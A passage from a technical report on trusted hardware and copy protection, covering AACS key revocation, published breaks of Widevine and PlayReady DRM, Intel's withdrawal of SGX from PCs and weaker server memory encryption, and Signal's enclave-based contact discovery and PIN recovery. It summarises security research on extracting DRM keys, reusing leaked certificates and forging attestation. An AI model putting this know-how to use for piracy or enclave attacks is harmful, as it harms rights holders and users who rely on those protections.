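starting keys and computes the rest from them. With 16 players, h is 4 and each player stores 10 keys. PowerDVD received 253 keys, which corresponds to an h of 22 and a tree of 2^22, or about 4.2 million, players. The full AACS tree appears to be much larger. The researchers believe that the consortium divided it into regions of this size so that a revocation in one region does not affect the others.

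The consortium has used this power. The researchers compared numbered versions of the key block from a series of discs. Between versions 61 and 70, the consortium revoked nine small ranges containing 45 device keys, and three of those ranges were in the part of the tree that PowerDVD uses. It had revoked another range of 1,000 device keys by version 72, and no more by version 76. The key blocks on two pressings of *Zombieland* had the same version number, but one contained an extra revocation.

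The consortium must find out whose keys a pirate used before it can revoke them. A newer version, AACS 2.1, uses different media keys for different groups of players, which helps trace a copy to a group. Van Schaik and colleagues advise CyberLink to split its customers into small groups with different device keys and use this tracing, so that a leaked set can be revoked quickly without affecting other customers.

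Intel can also revoke a stolen attestation key if it finds out about the theft, but under the older attestation scheme this works only for small numbers of keys. Quotes in that scheme hide which chip signed them, so for each signature on the revocation list, a chip has to prove that the signature was not its own. Each proof takes about 5 milliseconds, so a list of 720,000 entries would take an hour to process for each quote. At about $50 for a cheap processor, an attacker could buy that many chips for $36 million, then steal and publish their keys. Intel would have to either accept forged quotes or make attestation unusable for one group of processors. Nobody would spend $36 million to copy a film, but the calculation shows that Intel did not design the scheme for large-scale theft.

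### Security levels in streaming

A streaming service is in a better position than a disc maker because the player has to contact it for every film, so it can check the device each time. It can also avoid CyberLink's dilemma by sending a less secure device a lower-quality picture, which a disc does not allow.

The two main systems are Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady. Both work in roughly the same way. The app downloads the encrypted video and sends a request to a licence server, which identifies the device by its certificate. If the server accepts the device, it returns the content keys in a form that only the DRM software on that device should be able to open. Both companies grade devices by how well they guard these keys.

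| Level | Where the device handles keys and video | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | Both inside a TEE | HD and 4K |
| Widevine L2 | Keys inside a TEE, video outside | Almost none |
| Widevine L3 | Software only | Below HD on Android |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Protected by hardware | Highest quality, including 4K |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Protected mostly by software | Up to 1080p HD in tests on Windows |

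On Android phones the TEE is usually TrustZone, a design by the chip company ARM that splits the processor into an ordinary and a secure half. To meet L1, phone makers must install the secure components in the factory or deliver them by an approved secure method, according to Android Police's *Google's Widevine L3 DRM, used by Netflix, Hulu and HBO* (2019). OnePlus sold several phones with only L3, and Netflix would not play in 1080p on them.

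### Widevine

Researchers have broken L3 repeatedly. In January 2019 a British security researcher announced that breaking it had taken "a few evenings of work". In a report quoted in Slashdot's *Security Researcher Cracks Google's Widevine DRM (L3 Only)*, the news site ZDNet did not expect a wave of piracy, because the services reserve their best picture quality for the higher levels.

A French team went further and recovered the root key, the secret from which an L3 device derives its other protections. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) describes how they started with the L1 software. L1 is the stronger level, but Google had obfuscated the L3 code and not the L1 code, which even contained plain-language debugging messages. Once they understood L1, they knew what to look for in L3. The root key sits in a data structure that includes a fixed marker. *Breaking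 Widevine L3 in Android*, by the same team, explains that they searched the running program's memory for the marker and found the key next to it, unprotected, without having to undo the obfuscation. They estimated that Widevine was on more than five billion devices. They reported the flaw and gave the companies the extracted keys to revoke.

Google can mark an outdated device as revoked, but each streaming service decides whether to keep sending it content keys. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested ten streaming apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received updates. It ran Widevine version 3.1.0, while the current version in 2021 was 15.0. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set up the phone, and Amazon Prime Video switched to its own DRM library. The other six apps, including Netflix and Hulu, played their films, and the researchers obtained unprotected copies from all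 six.

The copies were below HD, so the services were not losing their highest-quality video. But like CyberLink, they had chosen to keep supporting customers with old devices, in this case phones, because those customers were paying too. Netflix, myCanal and Salto were also careless in a way unrelated to old phones, since they did not encrypt their audio tracks on any device.

L3 has not become much more secure, at least on devices that still run old versions. *Revisiting Widevine L3* (2025), a talk at the hack.lu security conference in October, presented another way to extract the root key from a legacy version. The method deliberately causes errors in the encryption and recovers the key from the faulty results, much as other researchers had done to SGX by lowering the voltage.

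L1 is harder to break because the owner cannot read the TEE's memory. But the Widevine program inside the TEE has to accept commands from the phone's ordinary operating system, which the owner can control, and an error in how it handles those commands can let an attacker in. In *Wideshears*, Zhao (2021) examined the command handling on phones with Qualcomm processors and broke L1 on them. Such an attack takes much more skill than searching memory for a marker, and it depends on the particular TEE, since Widevine needs a different version of its program for each one.

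### PlayReady

PlayReady's troubles in recent years come largely from the work of Adam Gowdiak, who runs Security Explorations, a research company that describes itself as a one-man shop. In December 2022, the company's *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022) disclosed an attack on the set-top boxes of the French broadcaster CANAL+. Gowdiak could use a fake device identity to get the content keys for every film in the broadcaster's on-demand library.

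About a year and a half later, CANAL+ shut down the on-demand service on the affected boxes, but Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady* found the shutdown still incomplete in July 2024. Microsoft had agreed early on that the certificate used in the attack was compromised, but it was not revoked until 12 August 2024, two years after Gowdiak reported it.

Gowdiak bypassed the revocation in less than an hour. By then he could also extract PlayReady private keys from Windows PCs, so he replaced the revoked identity in his tool with a Windows one. All the PlayReady certificates he had examined, from both Windows machines and CANAL+ boxes, traced back to the same root key. The licence server checked that a certificate came from Microsoft but not that it belonged to a CANAL+ box, so it accepted the Windows identity and sent the content keys.

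Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* explains the attacks on Windows. The simplest one exploits a moment during playback when the software holds the content key XORed with a fixed 128-bit number. Anyone who knows the number can recover the key by applying XOR again. Gowdiak found the same number in every version of Windows 10 he tested from August 2022 to April 2026. Windows 11 used a different number, which was also the same in every version he tested, up to March 2025.

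Many PCs also have hardware protection for PlayReady, but the owner can switch it off. None of the services he tested required it on Windows. They still sent keys to the software version, and he extracted keys issued by Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video, Canal+ Online and Sky Showtime. Windows 10, which used software protection by default on machines without the hardware, still had a 69% market share in March 2024, so requiring the hardware would have shut out many viewers.

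Stealing a PlayReady client's private keys is worse than stealing a content key, which unlocks only one film, because the thief can imitate the client outside Windows, request licences and decrypt the replies. The researchers similarly imitated PowerDVD with a stolen attestation key. In both cases, the server could not distinguish the imitation from the real client.

Microsoft told SecurityWeek that it was aware of a problem with "a subset of content" under software protection and was working with partners on it. Amazon said it had no evidence that anybody had used the technique against Prime Video. Gowdiak refused to submit the details through Microsoft's reporting scheme because he wanted a commercial agreement, but he gave the company everything for free two weeks before publishing in December 2024. He has an interest in making the flaws look serious, but he also published evidence that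 others could check. The licence files contain a cryptographic signature that matches only if the extracted keys are genuine.

Certificates for SL3000, the hardware level, also leaked in 2025. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported in July that an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had published them along with certificates for SL2000. Microsoft asked GitHub to remove the SL3000 certificates and said they let people pirate protected content, which more or less confirmed that they were real. Microsoft did not mention the SL2000 certificates, which stayed online.

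According to Red Hot Cyber, nobody has established where the SL3000 certificates came from. Someone may have extracted them from a device's TEE, or they may have leaked from a manufacturer or a careless engineer. A TEE cannot protect a key that leaks before it reaches the device. Carelessness is a plausible explanation, because in June 2024 a Microsoft engineer attached a 771-megabyte file containing internal PlayReady code, including parts for hardware protection, to a public forum post about a crash. The file stayed available for about two weeks after Gowdiak reported it.

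### Piracy and the industry's reply

Film studios can detect theft more easily than SCRT Labs, which could never be sure whether anybody had taken Secret Network's seed, because pirates publish what they take. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright disputes, wrote in April 2025 that content under Widevine reaches pirate sites "almost without exception" (*DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*). This shows that the protection as a whole rarely keeps a film off pirate sites for good. It does not prove that pirates break L1 every time, since they may use a weaker level, record the output of a screen or get a copy from somebody inside the industry.

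Pirates' tools are often older than the public reports of them. At the end of 2021, someone posted scripts on GitHub that downloaded HD video from Disney+, Amazon and Netflix, and on 31 December the studios' trade association asked GitHub to remove them. Most tools of this sort had already been circulating in private groups, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Takes Down Widevine Dump Forks Following MPA Complaint* (2022). Pirates have reason to keep their tools private, because publicity makes a fix more likely.

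The economics also favour the attacker. Gowdiak puts the price of a subscription in Poland at 10 to 15 euros a month, and one subscriber with the right tool can copy a film that earned hundreds of millions. Everyone else can then download the copy without having to break the protection. Short licences don't help much if the content keys stay the same. In the tests, Netflix's licences lasted 10 hours and HBO Max's 6 hours, but services issued the same keys for the same titles more than three weeks later.

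The industry argues that copy protection does not have to be perfect. *Why Streaming Antipiracy Needs to Move From Reactive to Preventive* (Scardilli, 2026) quotes Maria Malinkowitsch of Verimatrix, which sells anti-piracy technology, describing the aim as reducing the number of pirates to "a chasable amount". On this view, protection is worthwhile if it stops casual copying and delays professional pirates while a film is making most of its money.

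Delaying piracy is a sensible aim for films, because a new release loses value quickly and a studio whose film is pirated can still sell the next one. How well the protection works depends on how long it keeps each title off pirate sites. The same reasoning does not apply to enclaves that hold other kinds of secrets. A delay of a few months would have done little for the users of Secret Network, because a record of someone's payments can still embarrass them years later.

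The industry's other answer is that it can revoke keys. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that each PlayReady client can have different keys, so a service can refuse new licences to a compromised client without affecting the others. Microsoft also runs the authority that issues PlayReady certificates, as *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* explains, so it can withdraw them.

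Revoking a client, though, works only if somebody can identify it and the pirate can't easily get a replacement. PlayReady on Windows did badly on both counts. The certificates that Gowdiak examined never expired, and the field meant to identify each client contained only zeros. Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) reports that the service that issues new identities has no real authentication. It gave Gowdiak a valid identity for a computer that did not exist, and he found no limit on how many he could request.

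Google is still revoking outdated software. *Widevine L1 vs L2 vs L3*, a guide that the software company Fora Soft updated in November 2026, tells streaming services to plan for revocations of Widevine's desktop version. Amazon instead suspended Prime Video accounts that had used the leaked PlayReady certificates, and users of another tool for bypassing PlayReady also lost their accounts. Amazon could do this because it had detected the misuse and knew which accounts were responsible, regardless of what had happened inside the TEE.

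## Intel's removal of SGX from consumer processors and its redesign for servers

CyberLink's dilemma over unpatched PCs was temporary, because Intel was removing SGX from PCs altogether. In 2021, less than six years after introducing SGX, Intel began selling Core processors without it. Intel kept SGX on servers but redesigned it, with far more protected memory but less protection against attackers with physical access to the hardware.

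### What Intel announced

In the May 2022 revision of its datasheet for 11th-generation Core desktop processors, Intel (2022) lists SGX and three other features under "Deprecated Technologies" without giving a reason. Intel (2025) has a similar list for the 12th generation and adds that the processors no longer support anything on it. In the datasheet for 11th-generation laptop processors, Intel (2022) describes the benefits of SGX at length, but adds in a note that it may be available only in Xeon processors, the company's line for servers and workstations.

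Some customers learned of the removal by checking specifications. On Intel's support forum, a user called Virgil2019 noticed that the 11th generation lacked SGX and asked whether Intel was giving the technology up. Intel's support staff replied that they could not comment on future plans, but that server processors still had SGX. The technology press had reported the removal by 14 January 2022, when gHacks published *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022).

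Anil Rao, an Intel vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Rising to the Challenge*, a blog post linked from an Intel support page by 25 January 2022. Rao wrote that Intel had moved away from SGX on PCs towards "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its partners and the way people use PCs. He described SGX on Xeon as "full steam ahead". He did not mention the attacks on SGX, the slow spread of fixes or the cost of keeping the feature.

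Intel could have kept SGX in desktop chips, but made a product decision to remove it. Rao's list of processors with SGX includes the Xeon E-2300 series, which uses the same Rocket Lake design as the 11th-generation desktop processors that lack SGX.

### Discs that newer PCs cannot play

Because PowerDVD requires SGX, PCs with 11th-generation or newer Core processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, as Intel confirms in a support article. Ordinary 1080p discs still work. Someone who replaced an older PC with a new one could therefore lose the ability to play Ultra HD discs they already owned.

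CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* tells customers that supporting the format on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows is no longer feasible. The company suggests that they keep using a 7th- to 10th-generation processor. That advice is doubtful for Comet Lake processors, which belong to the 10th generation, because Dell tells its customers that Intel recommends against using SGX on Comet Lake machines.

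Even customers who keep an old PC may lose SGX support. CyberLink warns that new Intel drivers and firmware could remove it, and advises customers to check before updating those or Windows. TCB recovery depends on owners installing updates promptly, but this warning gives PowerDVD's customers a reason to delay them. Intel also expects to stop updating its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026. It will continue to support the Linux versions, but PowerDVD doesn't run on Linux.

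Removing SGX did little to stop copying. Researchers had already used keys extracted from PowerDVD to play a disc on a computer without SGX, so the removal mainly took playback away from people who had paid for the licensed player.

The change also worried people who ran enclaves on their own machines for Phala, a blockchain network. A user on its forum asked what the plan was for these operators, called "miners" on the network, now that Intel had "ditched" SGX.

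 The reply to Lister, in *Intel SGX & 11th gen CPUs*, was that Intel had dropped it only from consumer processors.

### The end of the older attestation service

Intel kept its older attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), running for about four years after removing SGX from new PCs. EPID relied on a central checking service, and Intel required a commercial licence for any live product that used it. Intel restricted access to the test version on 29 September 2024 and closed the whole service on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lives and that newer ones supported only the replacement.

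Intel did not name the customers who had to move. Secret Network's original design depended on the service because its nodes published Intel's signed attestation results on the blockchain. CyberLink's server checked quotes from consumer PCs, and according to Intel, all consumer processors with SGX supported EPID. Either would have had to switch by April 2025 if it still used EPID. A PC that has already stored PowerDVD's device keys does not need to attest again, but CyberLink would need another way to check the quote from a newly installed copy.

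The replacement is called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel burns a provisioning key into each processor and keeps a copy of it, but doesn't keep a copy of the key used for sealing. Intel uses its copy of the provisioning key to derive a signing key unique to that processor, and publishes a certificate for the signing key. An Intel enclave on the machine derives the same signing key and uses it to certify the attestation key, which links each quote to Intel's certificate.

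Intel says data-centre customers preferred this arrangement because it gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. A cloud company can download the certificates in bulk, so its servers don't have to contact Intel while they run. However, each service has to build its own system for checking quotes, as Intel's staff told a forum user, or use a checking service such as Intel's Trust Authority. Users also lose some privacy, because the certificate identifies a particular machine. This makes a stolen key easier to revoke, since Intel can withdraw that machine's certificate without requiring every other chip to prove that its key isn't the stolen one.

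Services that use DCAP still have to follow Intel's timetable. Intel set a deadline of 31 October 2025 for retiring two old versions of the interface that supplies the certificates, then moved it to 30 April 2026, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*.

### More memory, fewer checks

Client SGX, the version in PCs, protected only a small region of memory. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that run in enclaves, puts the limit at 128 MB. Intel's laptop datasheet gives 256 MB, and the poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest figure, 512 MB. This limit was tolerable for a disc player's keys but not for a hospital database, because a program that needed more memory had to keep moving data in and out of the region, which slowed it down.

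The limit came from client SGX's integrity check, which detects tampering with enclave data in memory. Whenever the processor writes a block of this data to memory, it increases a counter for that block and computes a check value from the data, the counter and a secret key. If somebody alters the data, the check value no longer matches when the processor reads the block back.

An attacker could instead save a block together with its valid check value and put both back later. For example, if an enclave counts wrong password guesses and locks after ten, the attacker could keep guessing by repeatedly restoring the memory from before the first guess. The counters prevent this replay, as long as the attacker can't restore old counters too. Client SGX therefore protects the counters with a tree of further counters and keeps the top level inside the chip, where an attacker on the memory bus can't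 reach it.

The tree grows with the memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, an Intel paper first published in March 2021, explain that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Going from 512 MB to 1 TB means multiplying it by

2^40 / 2^29 = 2^11 = 2,048

The tree would need four extra levels, because three would give a factor of only 8^3 = 512, short of the required 2,048. Each level takes up memory and can require another read before the processor can trust the data. Keeping the tree the same height would instead require storing 2,048 times as many counters on the chip.

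Intel removed the integrity tree from the server version of SGX, released in 2021. This version protects up to 512 GB of memory according to the survey, or 1 TB according to Chuang and colleagues, who are probably counting a machine with two processors. Johnson and colleagues compare SGX's protection before and after the tree's removal.

| Attack on enclave memory | Client SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
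| Software reads it | Protected | Protected |
| Software alters or replays it | Protected | Protected |
| Hardware reads it | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
| Hardware alters or replays it | Protected | Not protected |

Hostile software can sometimes make two addresses refer to the same place in memory, then use the one outside the enclave to change the enclave's data. The integrity tree would have detected the change. To protect against such software without the tree, server SGX uses a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to mark what an enclave wrote. If ordinary software reads a marked block, it gets a fixed, meaningless value. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

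That bit cannot reveal two addresses that both lie inside the protected region, so Intel's firmware checks for such pairs when the machine starts. A device that begins redirecting addresses only after start-up can evade this check, as one of the 2025 interposers did.

Johnson and colleagues did defend against some physical attacks. Servers often have several processors, and an enclave on one may need memory attached to another. They describe the link between processors as exposed and "therefore open to attack", so they protect it with encryption, integrity checks and replay protection. The wires to the memory chips are exposed too, but protecting the link required much less overhead. Data on the link arrive almost at once, and the two ends can keep count of the messages, whereas data in memory may sit for hours and need a stored counter for every block.

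### The same data, the same ciphertext

Removing the counters also changed the encryption. In client SGX, the ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) depends on a secret key K, the address A, the data P and the block's counter n. In simplified form,

C = P XOR F(K, A, n)

where F produces a random-looking string of bits. The counter increases at every write, so the ciphertext changes even if the data do not.

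Server SGX uses a standard method called AES-XTS. According to *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a more secure server TEE, it mixes in a value derived from the physical address. The ciphertext is then

C = E(K, A, P)

and nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. This is what makes the encryption deterministic, at least until the machine restarts with a new key. The same data at a different address still give a different ciphertext.

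Suppose an enclave writes a block of zeros to one address, then a block of ones, then zeros again. Someone recording the memory bus would see the following ciphertexts, which are invented and shortened here.

| Write | Data | Client SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000… | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| 2 | ffff… | b04a… | b04a… |
| 3 | 0000… | 29d3… | 7c1e… |

On the server, the observer can tell that the third value equals the first without decrypting either. This is harmless if the data never repeat, but if a secret can take only a few values, an attacker can learn the ciphertext of each and recognise it later. Researchers used this method in 2025 to recover attestation keys from fully updated servers.

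Intel's engineers knew about the weakness four years earlier. A note in their paper limits the protection to attackers who see the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data". The encryption works well against a thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, because the thief gets only a single snapshot, but an interposer records every change.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with new microcode. It offers an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends the mode as a defense against attacks that redirect addresses. It does not claim that the mode hides repeated values. Check values alone don't stop replay because, as *SecScale* explains, an attacker can restore an old value together with its old check value. The security company Fortanix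 has reported a potential replay attack to Intel.

### Whether servers were the right place

Home PCs were poorly suited to running enclaves that other people relied on, because fixes arrived late or never and the owner was often the attacker. As recently as March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX key from an older machine with a Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) replied that his test systems lacked the latest fixes and a recommended write protection, and that the work used flaws dating back as far as 2017. A cloud company, by contrast, has trained staff who can patch thousands of servers on a schedule and keep strangers away from them.

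This is a good argument for moving enclaves to servers, though Intel gave a different one. It also supports the new memory encryption, but only for customers who trust whoever guards the machine. Johnson and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, writing that cloud companies would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". With server SGX, a customer still has to trust the company to keep interposers off its memory bus. Anyone can also buy a server, as the researchers who attacked Secret Network did.

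Developers could easily miss the difference. Intel wanted SGX programs to work without changes on both PCs and servers, and kept the same name for both versions. A developer could move an enclave from a PC to a server without changing its code, and the enclave would lose its protection against physical tampering.

The people who relied on SGX had no say in any of these decisions, which were enough to strand PowerDVD's customers and shut down EPID without anyone breaking an enclave. Intel says that there are "currently no plans" to deprecate SGX on the Xeon Scalable processors that support it, but that does not commit it to keeping SGX. A service that needs enclaves for longer than Intel sells or supports them has to be able to move to something else.

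## Signal: contact discovery and key recovery

Signal, a messaging app from a non-profit foundation, runs enclaves on rented servers to protect users' data from Signal itself, whereas CyberLink put enclaves on its customers' PCs to protect its keys from those customers.

Signal uses enclaves for two tasks. Contact discovery finds the people in a user's address book who also have Signal. Key recovery lets someone who has lost their phone use a short PIN to get back their contacts and other account data. Messages do not depend on enclaves, because users' phones encrypt them and only the phones in a conversation have the keys.

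### Why hashed phone numbers are not private

An app can find a new user's friends by uploading the whole address book, as WhatsApp did when Kales, Rechberger and colleagues surveyed messaging apps for *Mobile Private Contact Discovery at Scale* (2019). An address book can identify a journalist's informants, and it can reveal things its owner never meant to tell anyone. The paper recounts that after WhatsApp shared its data with Facebook, Facebook suggested that strangers who saw the same psychiatrist become friends.

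Signal's app at first hashed each phone number in the user's contacts and uploaded a shortened version of the hash, which the server compared with the hashes of registered numbers. A hash can't be reversed directly, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, counted about 118 billion mobile numbers that people could register worldwide, almost 94 billion of them Austrian. With a password-cracking program and a consumer graphics card, they could hash all of them in under 150 seconds. An attacker who computes and stores the hashes in advance can look one up in 0.14 milliseconds.

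In *Technology preview*, Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike (moxie0, 2017), acknowledged that a server can almost always reverse such hashes. Signal's published server code kept no record of the lookups, but users could not tell whether the server was running that code. A hacker could have altered it to log every address book, or a government could have ordered Signal to do so.

### The enclave service of 2017

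Marlinspike solved this by doing the matching in an SGX enclave. The phone first requests a quote and checks that its measurement matches Signal's published code. Anyone can compile that code and confirm that it produces the same measurement. The phone then encrypts the address book for the enclave, which returns the matches.

Encrypting the enclave's memory was not enough to keep the contacts secret, because the operating system can still see which addresses the enclave reads. Suppose the enclave keeps the registered numbers in a hash table, where each number determines the address at which it is stored. To look up Alice's number, the enclave reads the address for that number. The operating system supplied the list of users, so it can work out the table's layout. It can also submit lookups for numbers it knows and watch which addresses the enclave reads. It can then identify a user's contacts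 from the addresses alone. The problem was worse because SGX's protected memory was too small for the list of users, which had to be stored outside the enclave.

The remedy is to make the enclave's memory accesses look the same whatever it is searching for. It could compare each contact with every registered user, continuing even after it finds a match. For a batch of 1,000 contacts and a billion users, that would take a trillion comparisons.

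Signal reversed the search. The enclave puts a batch of contacts, which can come from many people, into its own small hash table, then goes through the registered users once and looks up each one in that table. This takes a billion lookups regardless of the batch size, and the operating system sees the same complete pass every time.

The small table could still reveal contacts. The operating system can observe which registered user the enclave is checking at any moment, so if it could also detect which parts of the table were empty, it could rule out some users as contacts. To prevent this, the enclave writes to every part of the table once for each contact in the batch, using dummy writes for contacts that belong elsewhere. Every part receives the same number of writes, so full and empty parts look alike to the operating system.

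moxie0 points out one small leak that remains. Each compartment of the table has room for 12 contacts, so if 13 registered users belong in the same compartment, the operating system knows that they cannot all be in the batch. It doesn't learn whether any particular one of them is.

### Path ORAM

By 2022 the full scan had become too expensive. Signal wanted to let people hide their phone numbers and use usernames, which meant a larger database, and as a non-profit it paid for processor time with donations. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022), by Signal engineer Graeme Connell, describes the replacement.

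A binary search finds a number in a sorted list quickly. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. Searching a billion entries takes about 30 steps, because 2^30 is just over a billion. But which entries the program reads depends on the number, so anyone who knows the list and can see those reads can work out the number.

Signal kept the binary search and ran it on top of oblivious RAM (ORAM), a layer that keeps moving data around in memory so that the pattern of accesses reveals nothing about what the program wanted. The version it chose, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a tree. The tree starts from a single root, and each node splits in two until it reaches the leaves. Every block of data has a randomly chosen leaf and must sit somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read a block, the enclave does the following:

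1. It copies everything on the path to the block's leaf into a small temporary store.
2. It scans the whole store to find the block.
3. It picks a new random leaf for the block.
4. It writes the contents of the store back along the same path, putting each block only where that path overlaps with the path to the block's own leaf.

To fetch a block assigned to leaf 3 in a tree with four leaves, the enclave reads the root, the right-hand node below it, and leaf 3. If the block's new leaf is leaf 1, the enclave puts the block in the root, the only node that the paths to leaves 1 and 3 share. If the root is full, the block stays in the temporary store until a later access. The next time the enclave needs the block, it reads the path to leaf 1.

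The operating system sees the enclave read and rewrite one random path after another, but it cannot tell whether the enclave is fetching the same block again or a different one. Each lookup of a phone number produces a new access pattern, so an attacker who looks up a number to learn its pattern cannot use that pattern to recognize later lookups.

gconnell calculates the cost for the worst case, in which each node holds one block and each block holds one contact. A billion contacts then need about 2 billion nodes on about 30 levels. Each access reads 30 nodes and writes 30 nodes, and the binary search makes 30 accesses:

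30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800

| Method | Memory accesses to find one number among a billion | What the pattern reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 30 | Which number it was |
| Full scan | 1 billion | Nothing |
| Binary search with Path ORAM | About 1,800 | Nothing useful |

On these figures, Path ORAM needs about 1/555,555 as many accesses as the scan. The true reduction in work is smaller because the enclave also has to work out where each block can go, as Connell notes, and because one scan used to serve a whole batch of contacts.

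### The cryptographic alternative

Signal could in principle have used private set intersection instead of trusted hardware. These cryptographic protocols let two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

In one version, the server scrambles every registered number with a secret key and sends the scrambled list to the phone. The phone gets its own contacts scrambled with the same key through an exchange called an oblivious pseudorandom function. It disguises each number before sending it, the server applies the key, and the phone removes the disguise, so the server never sees the number and the phone never receives the key. The phone then compares the two scrambled lists.

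In 2017 moxie0 listed private set intersection among options that "don't work". Signal's developers had earlier called the academic research on it "quite a disappointment", a verdict that Kales and colleagues quote and try to overturn. The developers had reason to be disappointed, because the fastest existing protocol that could easily handle cheating users took more than 52 seconds on a phone to check one contact against about a million users.

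Kales and colleagues did far better. Their fastest protocol checked 1,024 contacts against 268 million users in 2.92 seconds over Wi-Fi, and they built it into a copy of Signal's Android app. But the phone first had to download the scrambled list of users, which was about 1 GiB even after compression. The list grows in proportion to the number of users, so it would be about 4 GiB for a billion users. That is a large download for somebody who has just installed a messaging app, especially on an expensive mobile connection. The researchers suggest ways to shrink it, such as spreading the database over several servers.

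They also argue that SGX offers no cryptographic guarantee and that flawed hardware can take years to replace, whereas developers can quickly fix flawed software with an update. Foreshadow had recently shown that the first point mattered in practice. However, their own protocol assumes that the server follows it correctly, even if the server also tries to learn users' data. Signal had turned to attestation so that users would not have to assume this.

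Christian Weinert worked on both this paper and the later study of hashing, which still describes private set intersection as too slow for services with billions of users. Signal's choice in 2017 was reasonable because the practical alternative was to keep using hashes that anyone could reverse.

Neither approach stops an outsider from looking up one number after another. Hagen and colleagues did this with all 506 million possible US mobile numbers and learned which ones had Signal accounts. It took them a few weeks with one laptop and a free app for registering new phone numbers. Contact discovery requires the enclave to answer such queries, so Signal can only limit how many each user may make.

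### Impersonating the enclave

A phone will send its owner's contacts to any server that presents a valid quote with the right measurement. In their 2020 paper SGAxe, van Schaik and colleagues showed that such quotes could be forged. Intel's attestation service approved a quote they had signed with an attestation key extracted from their own machine. The quote's measurement read "This enclave should not be trusted", and the field for the enclave's own data contained the opening of "Mary had a little lamb".

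The researchers argued that a malicious Signal server could use a stolen key in the same way. It could run a program that copied every address book and pass it off to phones as the published code. They did not try this on Signal. An attacker would also need control of the servers that phones connect to, and so would have to be Signal, its cloud provider or somebody who had broken into one of them. Secret Network, by contrast, sent its master key to anyone who joined with a vulnerable machine. Still, Signal introduced the enclave to keep out those same insiders and intruders.

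The paper also noted that Signal accepted machines with the verdict "software hardening needed", which Intel gives for flaws that the enclave's own code has to guard against. Accepting this verdict makes sense if the developer has added those defences, and Signal had been unusually thorough with its key-recovery enclave, using a tool to insert a barrier against speculative execution before every conditional branch. But such barriers did not protect against SGAxe, which could read an enclave's memory while its program was idle.

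Signal does not appear to have published a reply to the SGAxe paper, though its app should refuse to connect to a server whose operator falls too far behind on Intel's fixes. In September 2020, after SGAxe, Signal removed the old hashing method from its Android app, which increased its reliance on enclaves. This was sensible, because even a flawed enclave protects contacts better than a hash does.

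Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, considers Signal's marketing somewhat misleading. He argues that SGX helps Signal keep third parties out, but that users have to trust that Signal is not emulating the enclave in software. This overstates the problem as long as attestation works, because an emulator has no Intel-certified key. Sakkinen would be right if somebody at Signal had a stolen key.

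Errors in an enclave's code may let an attacker in without a stolen key. CyberInsider reports that security researchers at V12 found two critical errors in the code of Signal's contact discovery enclave, both of which a malicious server operator could exploit by interfering with the order of events. In the first, the code assumed that only one worker would handle each part of the user database, but the operator could start two. When the two workers collided, the operator could read any of the enclave's memory. In the second, the enclave checked that a client's record was valid, then marked it as in use in a separate step. The operator could pause the enclave between the two steps, swap in their own data and run their own code inside the enclave.

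V12 tested both attacks on SGX hardware matching the Microsoft Azure servers that Signal uses. Both extracted the private key that the enclave uses to set up encrypted connections. An operator with that key could impersonate the enclave and decrypt lookups. Signal has since fixed both errors.

Attestation would not have revealed the errors, because they were in the published code. The processor was genuine and the measurement matched that code. A phone can use a quote to check which program is running, but not whether the program is sound, so Signal depends on outsiders such as V12 to read the code.

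### Recovering data with a PIN

For years Signal kept no copy of anyone's contacts, because the phone's address book already stored them. But contacts known only by username aren't in the address book, so a user who lost their phone would lose those contacts for good. Signal therefore wanted to store an encrypted copy on its servers, and users needed a way to recover the encryption key without the phone.

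Most people can remember a PIN but not a random key. But a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer could try them all in less than three hours even if Signal made each guess take a full second.

Joshua Lund presented Signal's answer, Secure Value Recovery (SVR), under the name jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*. The phone puts the PIN through a deliberately slow calculation and derives two values from the result, a password for the enclave and a number called c1. It also generates a random 256-bit number, c2. The master key for the user's data combines the two:

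master key = HMAC(c1, c2)

HMAC is a standard way to hash one value using another as the key. The server only has to store c2, which it keeps in an enclave. A new phone recalculates c1 and the password from the PIN, sends the password to the enclave and receives c2. After a set number of wrong passwords, the enclave stops responding. If the limit is five, an attacker has a 0.05% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, and a higher chance if the user chose a common one such as 1234.

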